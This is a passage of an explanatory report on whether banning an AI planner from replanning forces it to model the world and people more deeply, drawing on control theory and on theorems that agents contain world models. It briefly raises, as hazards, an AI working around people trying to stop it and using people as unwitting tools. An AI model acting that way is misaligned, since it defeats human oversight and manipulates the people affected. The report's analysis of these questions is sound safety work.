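# Does forbidding an AI planner to replan force it to model the world and people more deeply?

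## What does it mean to forbid a planner to replan?

An AI planner is a system that takes a goal and some information about the world and outputs a plan. An executor, which may be a person, a company, another program or a machine, carries out the plan. One proposal for making powerful AI safer is to build systems that only plan, and to require them to hand over a complete plan that they may not revise once execution has begun. The reasoning is that a system that cannot see its plan run into obstacles cannot work around them, and some of those obstacles may be people trying to stop it.

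An objection to forbidding replanning is that it may remove one hazard but increase another. A planner that can revise its plan as it goes has much less to forecast. A planner that can't must predict more in advance, including more about how people will behave, and a system that predicts people's behaviour very well may itself be dangerous.

### A delivery round

Suppose a courier firm has one van and forty parcels to deliver on Tuesday. On Monday night, a program at the depot works out the order of the stops. The program is the planner and the driver is the executor. The horizon is the number of steps or length of time that a plan or prediction covers, which here is forty stops, or about nine hours.

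To prefer one order of stops over another, the program has to predict what each would lead to, including how slow the ring road is at half past eight and whether a van can park outside the pharmacy. The part of the program that makes these predictions is its world model, whether it is a table of average speeds or a very large neural network. Some of the predictions concern people, such as whether the customer at number 12 will still be at home at ten, whether the receptionist next door will sign for the customer's parcel, and whether the driver will follow an order of stops that looks absurd on the map. The part of the world model that makes these predictions about people is the human model.

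Now suppose the driver prints the list and follows it whatever happens. Engineers call this open-loop control, because the sequence is fixed in advance and nothing the driver sees on the way changes it. Suppose instead that the driver's phone reports the van's position and the traffic, and the program reorders the remaining stops whenever a jam forms. This is closed-loop control, because each choice depends on what has happened so far. The reports are feedback, meaning observations that can change what the driver does next, and the reordering is replanning.

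At eleven o'clock a water main bursts and the police close the high street. The program that replans needs only a report of the closure and a way to find another route. The printed list still works only if it happens to avoid the high street or leaves enough spare time for a detour, since nobody could have forecast the burst main on Monday. The customer at number 12, who leaves for work at odd times, is a more ordinary case. If she can send a message at nine, the program can move her stop without any information about her habits. If she cannot, the program needs a decent guess about when she will leave, and the firm might well want to keep a record of her mornings. The objection to the ban is that it would create the same need for guesses and records about people on a larger scale.

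The terms "open loop" and "closed loop" come from control theory, the engineering study of how to steer a system towards a target. Worley (2024), in *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, applies them to AI and argues for limits on closed-loop systems, because an open-loop system needs somebody else to improve it. This report uses his definition, in which an open-loop system executes plans but cannot change them in response to results. He notes that no real system is perfectly open-loop, because its outputs always have some effect on its inputs through the physical world, and that two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when joined. He adds that a system can be open at one level of description and closed at another, as when a language model keeps its parameters fixed but adjusts its behaviour to what has accumulated in its memory or context.

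In the delivery van example, a driver with a printed list who meets a closed street will still turn round and try the next one, so the driver's loop stays closed even though the planner's is open. How much the ban hurts performance therefore depends heavily on the executor. An experienced driver with a vague list may do nearly as well as before, but a robot that drives to coordinates and stops when it cannot reach them will do much worse. Discussions of the ban tend to confuse "the planner may not adapt" with "nobody may adapt", and the objection is much stronger against the second rule.

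### Where the idea of an AI that only plans comes from

The best-known early statement is from Karnofsky (2012), in the post *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a group that worked on the risks of superhuman AI. One of his complaints was that the Institute assumed such an AI would be an agent, a system that acts in the world to maximise something. He thought most software worked differently, and gave the example of Google Maps, which considers routes, scores them and displays the best. The user may follow the route, ignore it, or change some settings and look at another.

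Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent" by comparing two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise a parameter P, given an existing data set D. The agent then executes A, while the tool reports A to the user, along with the intermediate outcomes that A would probably cause and other actions that would also score well. He had sketched the idea as a short program a year earlier, in a telephone conversation with the investor Jaan Tallinn, published as an edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). The program uses a prediction function f, which is its world model, to predict the outcome of each possible action a from the data, and selects the action with the highest score, P(f(a, D)). Removing the instruction "execute A" does not change f. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) made roughly this point, arguing that a planning system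 and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behaviour.

The data D is fixed in this scheme. Some people had objected to Karnofsky that a tool would need to gather data to score its options, and that gathering data is already a way of acting. He answered that the tool uses D as it stands, perhaps with a small set of safe, pre-approved ways of fetching more, and that it can tell the user if further data would help and how to get it. The predictions must therefore rest on what was known when the user asked. But Tool AI as Karnofsky described it is looser than a ban on replanning, because the system may produce as many plans as people request and lacks only the power to carry them out.

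The same post also suggests the objection. In another passage, Karnofsky argues against designing a superhuman AI's values in advance, proving them safe and then switching it on. His overriding intuition, he writes, is that "complex plans usually fail when unaccompanied by feedback loops". He was criticizing the confidence of the people who would switch the AI on, but the remark applies just as well to a complex plan from a tool.

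*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes a more institutional version of the idea. Very high levels of machine ability could come as a collection of services, each performing a bounded task, with no single agent pursuing its own goals across all of them. Planning is one of the services. Drexler's worked example is designing engineered systems, which he counts as planning because it relates means to ends. One component talks with the client, and another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications. The core of the process then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. People compare the results, some designs go into use, and experience with them informs later ones.

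In this picture, feedback runs through the client, the screening of designs and the next round of development, and no component persistently pursues one goal in the world. Drexler says that people normally revise long-range strategies as circumstances and preferences change, so adopting one need not mean a long commitment. He also expects people to keep strategic choices for themselves, because the quality of those decisions matters more than their speed, and a machine that can make excellent decisions can equally well offer excellent options. So neither of the two writers who did most to popularise plan-giving AI proposed that a plan, once handed over, should stand whatever happens. That stricter idea has more than one version.

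### Three restrictions that share a name

The strictest version is a *blind handover*, in which the planner delivers its plan and receives no further information, such as the van's position or the number of parcels delivered. In its purest form, this also holds across plans, so Tuesday's results never reach the program that plans Wednesday. If engineers use those results to improve the program, they have closed the loop on a longer timescale, as Worley points out about open-loop systems in general.

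Under *observation without revision*, the planner receives reports but may not change the plan. For Tuesday's deliveries, this is no better than receiving no reports. Observations that cannot change anything are not feedback in the sense defined above, and the plan needed just as much foresight on Monday night. On Wednesday, the program can compare its predictions with what happened and improve its world model, but it cannot use the improvement until the next job. This restriction is also hard to maintain strictly. Drexler, writing about the part people play in AI research, distinguishes participating in a process from monitoring it, and defines monitoring as observation that can prompt an intervention. If the program can raise an alarm and a manager can then recall the van, the plan is again open to feedback, through the manager.

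*Replanning on request* lets the planner revise, but only when people call it again. Google Maps on a phone with live updates switched off works like this, as do Karnofsky's tool and Drexler's strategic advice. The planner doesn't control when the next call comes and has to predict well what happens until then, so the strength of the restriction depends mostly on how often people call. A dispatcher who asks for a new route every ten minutes barely restricts the planner, while one who asks only after the last parcel is delivered has in effect imposed a blind handover. Replanning on request also leaves it to people to notice that the plan is failing. A driver will notice a closed road, but if a plan's effects take years to show, or its failure looks like success for a while, people may call too late or not at all.

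The objection therefore applies in full to a blind handover. For any single plan, it applies equally to observation without revision. Against replanning on request, it becomes stronger as the interval between requests grows. Anyone who defends "a planner that can't replan" by pointing to Google Maps is defending the mildest of these rules, so an argument against the strictest one doesn't refute their position.

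### The argument in four premises

1. Feedback substitutes for prediction. An agent that can observe and correct needs to foresee less than one that cannot.
2. A planner without feedback therefore needs better prediction if it is to succeed equally often.
3. Where a plan depends on what people will do, part of that better prediction has to be a better human model.
4. Better world models, and better human models above all, are dangerous capabilities.

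From these it follows that forbidding a planner to replan creates a demand for dangerous capabilities.

Premise 1 is a claim about control in general, including thermostats and ships. Feedback only partly substitutes for a world model, because even the program that reorders the stops in traffic has to predict how long each remaining road will take. If a competent agent already needs a very good model while it is free to replan, the ban may add little. Whether Premise 3 holds depends on the plan, since getting a town to accept a new reservoir is almost entirely a matter of people's wishes, while folding a protein hardly involves them.

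Premise 4 is about harm, a concern with a respectable history. Drawing on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Drexler names the traits that could make a question-answering system hazardous: strong abilities to model the outside world, to form plans and to communicate with people. The fear was that such a system might use people as unwitting tools. A planner forms plans by definition, and the ban on replanning is supposed to improve its modelling as well. But Drexler also expects great demand for systems with all of these traits, and he thinks developers can provide them safely by dividing the work among components with narrow tasks. He even counts models of what people approve and disapprove of among the resources for keeping AI under control. To support the premise, we therefore need to explain what a planner's knowledge of people would be used for, and by whom, as well as observe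 that it knows a lot about them.

However, the argument depends most on the words "equally often" in Premise 2. In an invented example, the van delivers 38 of its 40 parcels on time when the program can reorder the stops, and 33 when it cannot. The firm could buy better traffic forecasts and start recording when its customers are at home, as the objection predicts. It could also accept 33 on-time deliveries, promise delivery "in the afternoon" instead of within a given hour, load thirty parcels and leave slack between them, or install lockers so that nobody has to be at home. Of these options, only the forecasts and records would give the planner a deeper model of the world or people.

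A planner's success depends on at least three things: how good its model is, how much feedback it gets, and how hard its goal is. If the feedback is removed, the model has to improve only if the goal and the success rate must both stay the same. The argument that forbidding replanning forces deeper modeling therefore tacitly assumes that people will hold a planner without feedback to the same goals and success rate as one with it. Whether they will depends on customers, competitors and regulators, and can't be settled by planning theory. A courier whose rival reroutes in traffic will feel obliged to match the rival's results. But a government that forbids replanning by law could, in the same law, restrict what anyone may ask such planners to do.

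The condition may not be easy to drop. People want plan-giving AI because they want plans that work, and when the stakes are high, a failed plan does harm itself. If a vaccination programme reaches fewer people because nobody could adjust it, more people die, so its managers would have good reason to pay for better forecasts.

Even where people do insist on the old success rate, the planner may not be able to reach it. Developers would have to train it on more data or use a training process that rewards plans for succeeding without revision. Some requirements can't be met however good the model is, since no amount of training would have let the depot know about the water main.

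## How does feedback do the work of prediction?

Anyone with a pocket calculator can check Premise 1, the claim that feedback substitutes for prediction. The simplest system that shows the effect is a single number that changes from step to step:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + noise

Here x is the distance between how things are and how they should be, and t counts the steps. The control u is the push that the planner or executor applies, and the noise is a new random disturbance at each step. The number a determines what happens to an error that nobody corrects. For the courier, x might be how many minutes late the van is. If the round has no slack, a delay at the third stop is still there at the thirtieth, and a is 1. If the timetable has a few spare minutes at each stop, delays shrink and a is less than 1. If a late van runs into school traffic and then arrives after customers have gone out,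 the delay grows and a is greater than 1.

### When errors grow

If a = 1.2 and we ignore noise for now, an uncorrected error grows 38-fold in 20 steps and 1,470-fold in 40. This is compounding error, in which each predicted step becomes the basis of the next. If the final error may be at most 1, an open-loop planner needs the starting position to within 0.026 for a 20-step plan and to within 0.0007 for a 40-step plan. Doubling the horizon from 20 steps to 40 thus requires 38 times the precision. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds only 12 or 13 steps to the plan.

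Mistakes about a compound in the same way. Suppose the planner knows that x starts at exactly 1 but has only a guess, â, for a. It plans one push of −â and nothing further, because it calculates that this push will bring x to zero. If â is 1.21, which is wrong by less than one per cent, the push leaves an error of 0.01, which grows to 0.32 by step 20 and about 12 by step 40. For x to finish within 1 of zero, the guess has to be within 0.03 of the true value for a 20-step plan and within 0.0008 for a 40-step plan.

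If the planner instead observes x at every step and applies u = −â·x, each step multiplies the error by (a − â), so the error shrinks whenever a and â differ by less than 1. Any guess between 0.2 and 2.2 works for a plan of any length, whereas the open-loop planner needed a to three decimal places for 40 steps. A guess of â = 0.3 wrongly implies that errors shrink without control, but feedback still multiplies the error by 0.9 at each step, reducing it from 1 to 0.12 after 20 steps.

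Feedback has this effect because each observation replaces all the earlier forecasts, so a mistake in the model can do damage for only one step before the next measurement shows the result. The planner still needs some model, though. With â = 2.5, every correction overshoots, so the error changes sign and grows by a factor of 1.3 each time, and the planner would do better to leave the system alone.

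### When the future is random

So far, the planner has lacked only information that a better measurement or a better guess could supply, but it can't know the noise in advance. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and the planner has a perfect model, makes one exact observation, and cancels all the error it can see. The table shows the typical size of x (one standard deviation) after the planner has gone a given number of steps without observing again.

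| Steps since the last observation | a = 1.2 | a = 1 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1σ | 1σ | 1σ |
| 5 | 3.4σ | 2.2σ | 1.6σ |
| 10 | 9.2σ | 3.2σ | 1.7σ |
| 20 | 58σ | 4.5σ | 1.7σ |
| 40 | 2,200σ | 6.3σ | 1.7σ |

The lower rows represent a blind handover of a plan with 20 or 40 steps, and the upper rows represent replanning on request at short intervals. At a = 1.2, a dispatcher who asks for a new plan every five steps keeps the error within a few σ, while one who asks every twenty steps prevents almost none of the error. At a = 0.8, the frequency of requests makes almost no difference.

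The model behind these figures is already perfect, so better modelling can't lower them, but feedback can. The badly mistaken planner with â = 0.3, observing at every step, holds the spread at about 2.3σ for as long as it runs, whereas the perfect model without observations reaches 58σ by step 20. If σ is 0.01, a is 1.2 and the typical final error may be at most 1, a planner that makes no observations can plan at most 23 steps, even with a perfect model.

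Irreducible uncertainty also limits how much a planner can usefully learn. With a = 1.2, an initial error e contributes 38e to the error at step 20, and the noise contributes 58σ. Both then grow by the same factor at every step. So once the planner knows the start to within about 1.5σ, the noise contributes as much error as the initial error does, and measuring the start more precisely soon stops helping, however long the plan is.

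Reducible and irreducible uncertainty are harder to separate in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow exponentially. If you knew the exact present state of a deterministic system, you could predict its future. But Lozano-Durán and Arranz (2022) point out in *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* that even a little noise makes the future of a chaotic system uncertain over long times. Uncertainty that is reducible over ten steps may therefore be irreducible in practice over a hundred.

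The effect of the ban depends on a. At 0.8, a planner that cannot replan loses little, because old errors die away on their own. It still gains from an accurate model of any steady push on the system, because ignoring the push leaves x off by five times its size, whether the plan has forty steps or four hundred. At a = 1, errors persist without multiplying, and the accuracy the planner needs rises slowly with plan length. The required accuracy rises rapidly only when a is greater than 1, and even then a better model helps only with the reducible part of the error. Premise 2 therefore holds where errors grow and better knowledge could remove them, but where they grow by chance, a planner without feedback just does worse.

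### How much is one bit of feedback worth?

The physicists Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much feedback can add to a single action. They measure uncertainty by entropy, the average number of yes-or-no answers, or bits, needed to identify the state of a system. If the possible states have probabilities p, the entropy H(X) is the sum of −p·log₂(p) over all of them. A fair coin before the toss has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that is certain to land heads has none. Their theorem is:

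ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

The left side is the fall in entropy that a controller achieves when its action depends on what it has observed. The first term on the right is the largest fall that any fixed action could achieve without observation. The last term is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. This term is zero by definition in open-loop control.

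Their example is a system with two states, 0 and 1, equally likely at the start. The controller can leave the state alone or flip it, and the goal is to end at 0. If the controller acts without observing the state, neither action helps, because 0 and 1 remain equally likely. If it observes the state first, it can flip the 1s and leave the 0s, and the result is always 0. It has gathered one bit of information and removed one bit of uncertainty, which is the most the limit allows. In the longer *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd repeat the example with a sensor that is sometimes wrong. A sensor that errs 11 per cent of the time provides about half a bit, and the controller removes about half a bit.

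Two changes to the example show what else could replace the observation. First, suppose the controller has a third action, "set to 0", which sends both states to the same place. Then it needs no information. Parcel lockers give a courier a similar option. Second, suppose the controller has only its two original actions, but a reliable forecast has told it that the state will be 1. Then it can flip the state without looking. If we rearrange the inequality, the final entropy is at least H(X) − ΔH(open) − I(X; C). A forecast lowers the first term, a more forgiving action raises the second, and an observation raises the third. In this setting, one bit of foresight lowers the limit as much as one bit of feedback, which is a precise form of Premise 1.

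But the theorem only sets an upper limit on what feedback can add, while Premise 1 requires that feedback add something in practice. A controller may gather many bits of information and make no good use of them. It may also end in a state that is completely certain but wrong, as when it sets every 0 to 1. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite of control and say that control requires more.

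For a given starting distribution, one bit of information can improve the result by more than one bit, although the usual short version of the theorem rules this out. Suppose a ball is in one of four cups with equal chances, so the initial uncertainty is two bits. One action tips whatever is in cups 1 and 2 into a bowl, and another does the same for cups 3 and 4. A controller acting blind gets the ball into the bowl half the time and otherwise leaves it in one of two cups, so 1.5 bits remain. If it first learns which pair of cups holds the ball, which is one bit, it gets the ball into the bowl every time and no uncertainty remains. That one bit has improved the result by 1.5 bits. This is consistent with the theorem because its open-loop term, as Touchette and Lloyd define it in the longer paper, is the best that a fixed action could do from *any* starting distribution. If the ball were certain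 to be in cup 1 or 2, with equal chances, tipping those cups would remove a full bit, compared with half a bit from the distribution that the controller actually faces.

### Why the theorem does not cover long plans

The inequality covers one observation followed by one action, so it can't simply be added up over forty steps to find how many more bits of foresight a plan without feedback needs. Touchette and Lloyd warn against applying the inequality directly to a continuing process and offer a revised version, which counts only what the controller learns at each moment beyond what its past actions already reflect.

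Cao and Feito (2012) explain in *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* that when a controller acts repeatedly on a system before it has had time to settle, successive measurements overlap, and only the new part of each one reduces the entropy. For example, a driver who reports the same traffic jam at 10:00 and 10:05 has not given the depot twice the information. Cao and Feito also list as an open problem how far a given amount of information can improve other kinds of performance. The known limits do not all scale with information in the same way. In a device that switches a force field on and off to drive randomly jostled particles in one direction, the limit on the extra flow from feedback is proportional to the square root of the information per step, while the limit on the extra power is proportional to the information. We therefore can't tell from these results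 how much extra modelling would compensate for the loss of feedback over a long plan.

One of Touchette and Lloyd's own simulations shows repeated feedback over many steps. It uses the logistic map, a formula that multiplies r by x and by 1 − x to get the next x. At r = 3.7825, x never settles down. At each step where x is close to a target of about 0.74, their controller nudges r in proportion to x's distance from the target. They switched the controller on at step 50 and off at step 150. In between, x stayed near the target, and the erratic motion returned as soon as the nudges stopped. Predicting x a hundred steps ahead would have required extreme precision, whereas the controller used a target, a rule for the size of the nudge and a fresh measurement at each step.

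### How little feedback is enough?

Control theorists know exactly how much observation it takes to keep an unstable linear system like the one above from running away. By the data-rate theorem, a controller can keep a one-number system bounded if and only if it receives more than log₂(a) bits per step. For a = 1.2, that is 0.26 bits, or slightly more than one yes-or-no answer every four steps. *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) recounts the theorem's history and credits Tatikonda and Mitter with extending it to systems with many interacting numbers, where the requirement is the sum of such terms over every direction in which errors grow. It credits Nair and Evans with proving that the same rate is necessary and sufficient when the disturbances have no upper limit and the aim is to keep the mean squared error bounded.

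In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) show that when a controller receives a message of fixed size at every step, one bit per step is enough for 1 ≤ a < 2. If the disturbances never exceed some size B, the sensor can report only whether x is above or below zero, and the controller pushes the other way by an amount it calculates from a and B. This eventually holds x within B/(1 − a/2), which is 2.5B for a = 1.2. For the courier, this would be like the driver being able to tell the depot only "early" or "late".

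Under a blind handover the data rate is zero, which is too low to stabilise a system with any a greater than 1. However precisely the planner knows the start, the error will eventually pass any limit people set. A finite improvement in the model can only postpone this, whereas a small, steady flow of observations can keep the error within limits indefinitely. Postponement may still be enough, because real plans end.

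A controller can make up for a less accurate model with more feedback, up to a limit. Okano and Ishii (2014), in *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties*, calculated how much more is needed for a particular class of controllers that know the growth factor a only to within some margin. Take a system whose errors roughly double at each step. If the controller knows a exactly, it needs more than 1 bit per step. By their formula, the requirement rises to about 1.4 bits if a may be off by 0.5 in either direction, and to about 2.2 bits if it may be off by 0.9. At a margin of 1 the requirement becomes infinite, and beyond that no amount of observation is enough for a controller of this kind. This is the same limit as in the simple system above, where the guess â had to lie within 1 of the truth.

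These exact figures apply only to linear systems. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) emphasises that, for nonlinear systems, holding the system near a point, keeping it inside a region and keeping it stable in the long run are fundamentally different problems. One formula therefore no longer covers all three. A company's expansion or a vaccination programme is nonlinear, and nobody knows its value of a. But we can still ask whether a small early mistake in such a plan tends to fade, persist or multiply.

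### The outfielder

A baseball outfielder has about three seconds to reach a ball hit high into the air. The outfielder could work out where the ball will land and run there. Without air resistance, this takes only school physics, but the answer is sensitive to the inputs. If the ball travels 15 metres in three seconds, overestimating its launch speed by 5 per cent puts the predicted landing point about 1.5 metres too far away, even before accounting for wind and spin.

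The other way is to watch the ball and run so that its position in the field of view follows a certain pattern. In the version popularized by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the fielder adjusts running speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. A more exact version goes back to Chapman's 1968 paper *Catching a baseball*. Suppose the ball has horizontal speed v and stays in the air for T seconds, with gravity g. After t seconds its height is g·t·(T − t)/2, and its horizontal distance from the landing point is v·(T − t). For somebody standing at the landing point, the tangent of the angle up to the ball is the height divided by the distance. The factor T − t cancels, leaving g·t/(2v), which rises at a steady rate. If the tangent rises faster and faster, the ball will go over the fielder's head, and if its rise slows, the ball will drop in front. The fielder can therefore run back or forward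 without knowing the landing point, and a gust of wind changes the angle that the fielder is already watching. The roboticist Rodney Brooks summarized the general idea by saying that the world is its own best model.

*Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016) describes mixed evidence about which method people use. Experiments with running catchers support several watch-and-adjust rules. The catchers tend to follow curved paths, which would be surprising if they knew where the ball would land. But people also anticipate where a thrown tennis ball will bounce, and they seem to use an internal model of gravity to time a catch. The best outfielders can turn their backs on the ball, run to the landing point and wait.

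Belousov and colleagues asked which behaviour would be best for a catcher with human limits. Their simulated catcher has a noisy view of the ball, clearest at the centre of its gaze, runs more slowly backwards than forwards, and reacts after a delay. At every moment it plans the rest of its run using an internal model of the ball's flight, carries out the first step, observes again and replans. When the ball landed about six metres from where the catcher started, as in the human experiments, the catcher kept its eyes on the ball and its path satisfied all four of the best-known rules about as precisely as the human paths had. When the ball went too far overhead to reach by running backwards, the catcher turned away, sprinted to where its model predicted the ball would land, and looked round again near the end, which none of the four rules describes.

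They then varied two ratios, averaging ten runs at each setting. The first was the randomness of the ball's flight relative to the noise in the catcher's view, and the second was reaction time relative to flight time. With a predictable ball and slow reactions, the best policy was to trust the model and run. With an erratic ball, the catcher did better to turn round and look several times. When the ball was erratic and reactions were slow, the catcher missed. They say the best policy favoured watching because long forecasts from a very noisy model "effectively become guessing".

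The simulated catcher that obeyed the watch-and-adjust rules had a full model of the ball's flight and constantly replanned with it. An observer who saw only its path could not have told whether it was using a model. This weakens the argument from Gigerenzer's side of the debate, which takes the rules as evidence that people do without complicated prediction. The outfielder example does support Premise 1, because it shows that a good catch doesn't need a long-range forecast when feedback is quick. But it doesn't show that an agent with feedback will lack the ability to make one.

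The choice between the methods also depends on the pursuer's goal. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best routes for pursuing a target that moves at constant velocity. These routes range between heading straight for the predicted meeting point and moving towards the target's current position. A pursuer that only has to save effort heads for the predicted point. If the objective also rewards being close to the target along the way, moving towards its current position becomes more attractive, even though the target's motion is regular.

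A blind handover is like a reaction time longer than the ball's flight. The catcher gets one look as the ball leaves the bat, then has to run with its eyes shut. If the ball flies predictably, a better model will bring the catcher closer to the landing point, so a designer who insists on catches has a reason to build one. Whether learning systems acquire better models under this pressure is a question for experiment. In gusting wind, even a catcher with a perfect model will often miss, and the designer would do better to give it a larger glove.

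## How good a world model does an agent need even when it may replan?

Only the extra modelling that a ban on replanning requires counts as an objection to the ban. The strength of that objection therefore depends on how good a world model an agent needs even when it may replan.

Rodney Brooks, who called the world its own best model, argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that all intelligent behaviour could emerge in agents that act, observe and act again without learning an explicit representation of their surroundings. Richens, Abel and colleagues concede in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that machine learning has largely supported his view, since developers have trained agents for a wide range of tasks without building a world model into them. But they also point to mounting evidence that such agents learn world models implicitly.

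Yudkowsky took nearly the opposite view in his *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He divided Karnofsky's imagined planner into four parts, which work out what the user wants, predict the consequences of actions, search for a good plan and explain the plan to the user. An agent that acts for itself could do without the explanations but would need the rest. Yudkowsky's list doesn't specify how good each part must be, and one of his examples shows that predicting well isn't enough to plan well. Anyone can predict exactly what a turn of a Rubik's Cube will do, but by his account it took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A ban on replanning wouldn't handicap a cube solver, because nothing unexpected happens between turns.

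### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues found a way to calculate how accurate a competent agent's predictions must be, at least in a world with a finite number of states. The agent can see which state it is in, has at least two actions to choose from, and can get from any state to any other. The probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. A world model here is a table that gives, for every state s, action a and possible next state s′, an estimate P̂ of the true probability P that a leads from s to s′.

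An agent is anything that takes a goal and the history so far and picks the next action. Two numbers describe how competent it is. The *goal depth* n is the number of sub-goals it can be asked to achieve in order, so "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3. If a goal offers alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer, its depth is that of the longest alternative. The *failure rate* δ limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible one. An agent with δ = 0.1 achieves every goal up to depth n at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible agent. If bad luck limits the best possible agent to succeeding half the time, this agent must succeed at least 45 per cent of the time.

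The proof has the agent bet on how often something will happen. Suppose the space outside the pharmacy is free on 60 per cent of visits, and the depot gives the van's program a goal it can meet in either of two ways: press a green button and then find the space free on at most k of the next 20 visits, or press a red button and then find it free on more than k. Red succeeds about 60 per cent of the time when k is 11, and green succeeds about 58 per cent of the time when k is 12. A perfect agent therefore presses red for every k up to 11 and green from 12 onwards. An outsider who sees only which button it presses can estimate how often the space is free by taking the k at which the agent switches to green, 12, subtracting a half and dividing by 20. This gives 0.575, close to the true 0.6.

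An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, because a wrong bet costs little when the two sides are almost equally likely. But it can't be far out. Even with a failure rate of 0.5, the agent in this example has to switch at 11, 12 or 13, and the outsider's estimate lies between 0.525 and 0.625. By repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome, the outsider can reconstruct the whole table. For each probability, the error satisfies

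|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each visit adds two sub-goals and the button adds one, so 20 visits amount to a goal depth of 41. For a probability of 0.5, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.105 | 0.141 | 0.316 |
| 201 | 0.053 | 0.071 | 0.158 |
| 801 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.079 |

Making the goals roughly four times as deep halves the error. The last column is the most surprising, because the behaviour of an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate still reveals a good deal about its world if its goals are deep enough. Rare events are an exception. For P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.021, twice the probability itself, so a very competent courier program may not model burst water mains at all.

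Richens and colleagues claim only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains the information in the table. The agent need not use that information to plan. A giant list of the right first move for every goal would also pass the test.

They also tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent had learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random wandering. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the reconstructed probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them, but the reconstruction still worked. The experiment is weak evidence against Brooks, however, because each agent had learned an explicit model from its wandering and planned with it. We therefore can't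 tell from the results whether an agent built without a model would have acquired one.

### Choices that feedback cannot repair

The agents in this theorem receive feedback. After placing its bet, the agent in the proof reaches the right state by trial and error, continuing from wherever it lands. But the outsider learns only from the first action, which the agent cannot take back. If the program could change its bet after ten visits, it would need to know much less about parking at the start. The theorem is therefore compatible with Premise 1, the claim that feedback substitutes for prediction. It shows that even a replanning agent needs a model for the choices it can't reverse, such as where to build a warehouse. The agent can usually reverse a choice like which street to try first.

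The theorem also doesn't give the accuracy that a fixed plan requires, which may be much greater. Suppose a plan has 40 steps, each step works with probability 0.99, and a single failure ruins the plan. The plan then succeeds 67 per cent of the time. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and a goal depth of 201, the formula allows an error of about 0.01 in each step's probability, so the plan's true success rate could be anywhere from 45 to 100 per cent. To forecast that rate to within five percentage points, a planner that makes the same error at every step would need each probability to within about 0.002, and the formula guarantees that accuracy only at a depth of about 6,400. An agent that can notice a failed step and repeat it has little use for the extra precision, since it hardly matters whether it repeats one step in a hundred or two in a hundred.

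Some replanning agents need no model of this kind. Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if it pursues only goals that its next action must achieve. To do this perfectly, it has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely. For example, a driver can always pick the clearer of two roads without knowing whether the chance of a jam is 1 per cent or 90. Their proof uses a world in which all actions have the same effects. Any choice is then perfect, whatever the probabilities are, so an outsider can infer nothing about the probabilities from the agent's choices. Similarly, the controller in the one-number system kept x under control even though its guess for the growth factor was badly wrong.

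So a ban on replanning adds most to the world model an agent needs when the agent could otherwise reach a distant goal through short-sighted corrections, as the outfielder does by watching the ball. It adds less when the agent must choose at the start between long, mutually exclusive courses of action, because that choice requires much of the same model even if the agent may replan.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to worlds they can't fully see. By tossing a coin on every either-or goal of this kind, an agent can always reach at least half the best possible success rate while revealing nothing about its world model, so the result requires δ to be below one half. The limits on the error are also looser, at about 0.19 for a depth of 51 and 0.08 for a depth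 of 201 when P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1.

When extended to hidden states, the theorem holds even for an agent that observes nothing. After placing its bet, such an agent can move at random, and it will eventually visit the right state as often as the goal requires, because the goal has no deadline. These moves could even come from an endless random list written in advance. So for these goals, an agent needs the same knowledge with or without feedback, and forbidding replanning would not require it to know more.

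Few real tasks are like that. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent had to balance success against speed. The goals also refer to the true state of the world, so the agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, a perfect agent would not need to know anything about the probabilities.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) sets tasks in terms of observations and assumes only that the agent does well on average. In a partly hidden world, such an agent must remember enough to tell apart past experiences that call for clearly different predictions, but an outsider generally can't recover the hidden probabilities. How finely the agent must distinguish depends on how much its mistakes reduce its success. An agent that always takes the wrong side of a 60–40 bet loses a third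 of its achievable successes. On a 51–49 bet it loses only 4 per cent, so it may never learn which side is better. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test. An agent may therefore be excellent at a narrow job and still have a very patchy model of the world.

### The good regulator and the internal model

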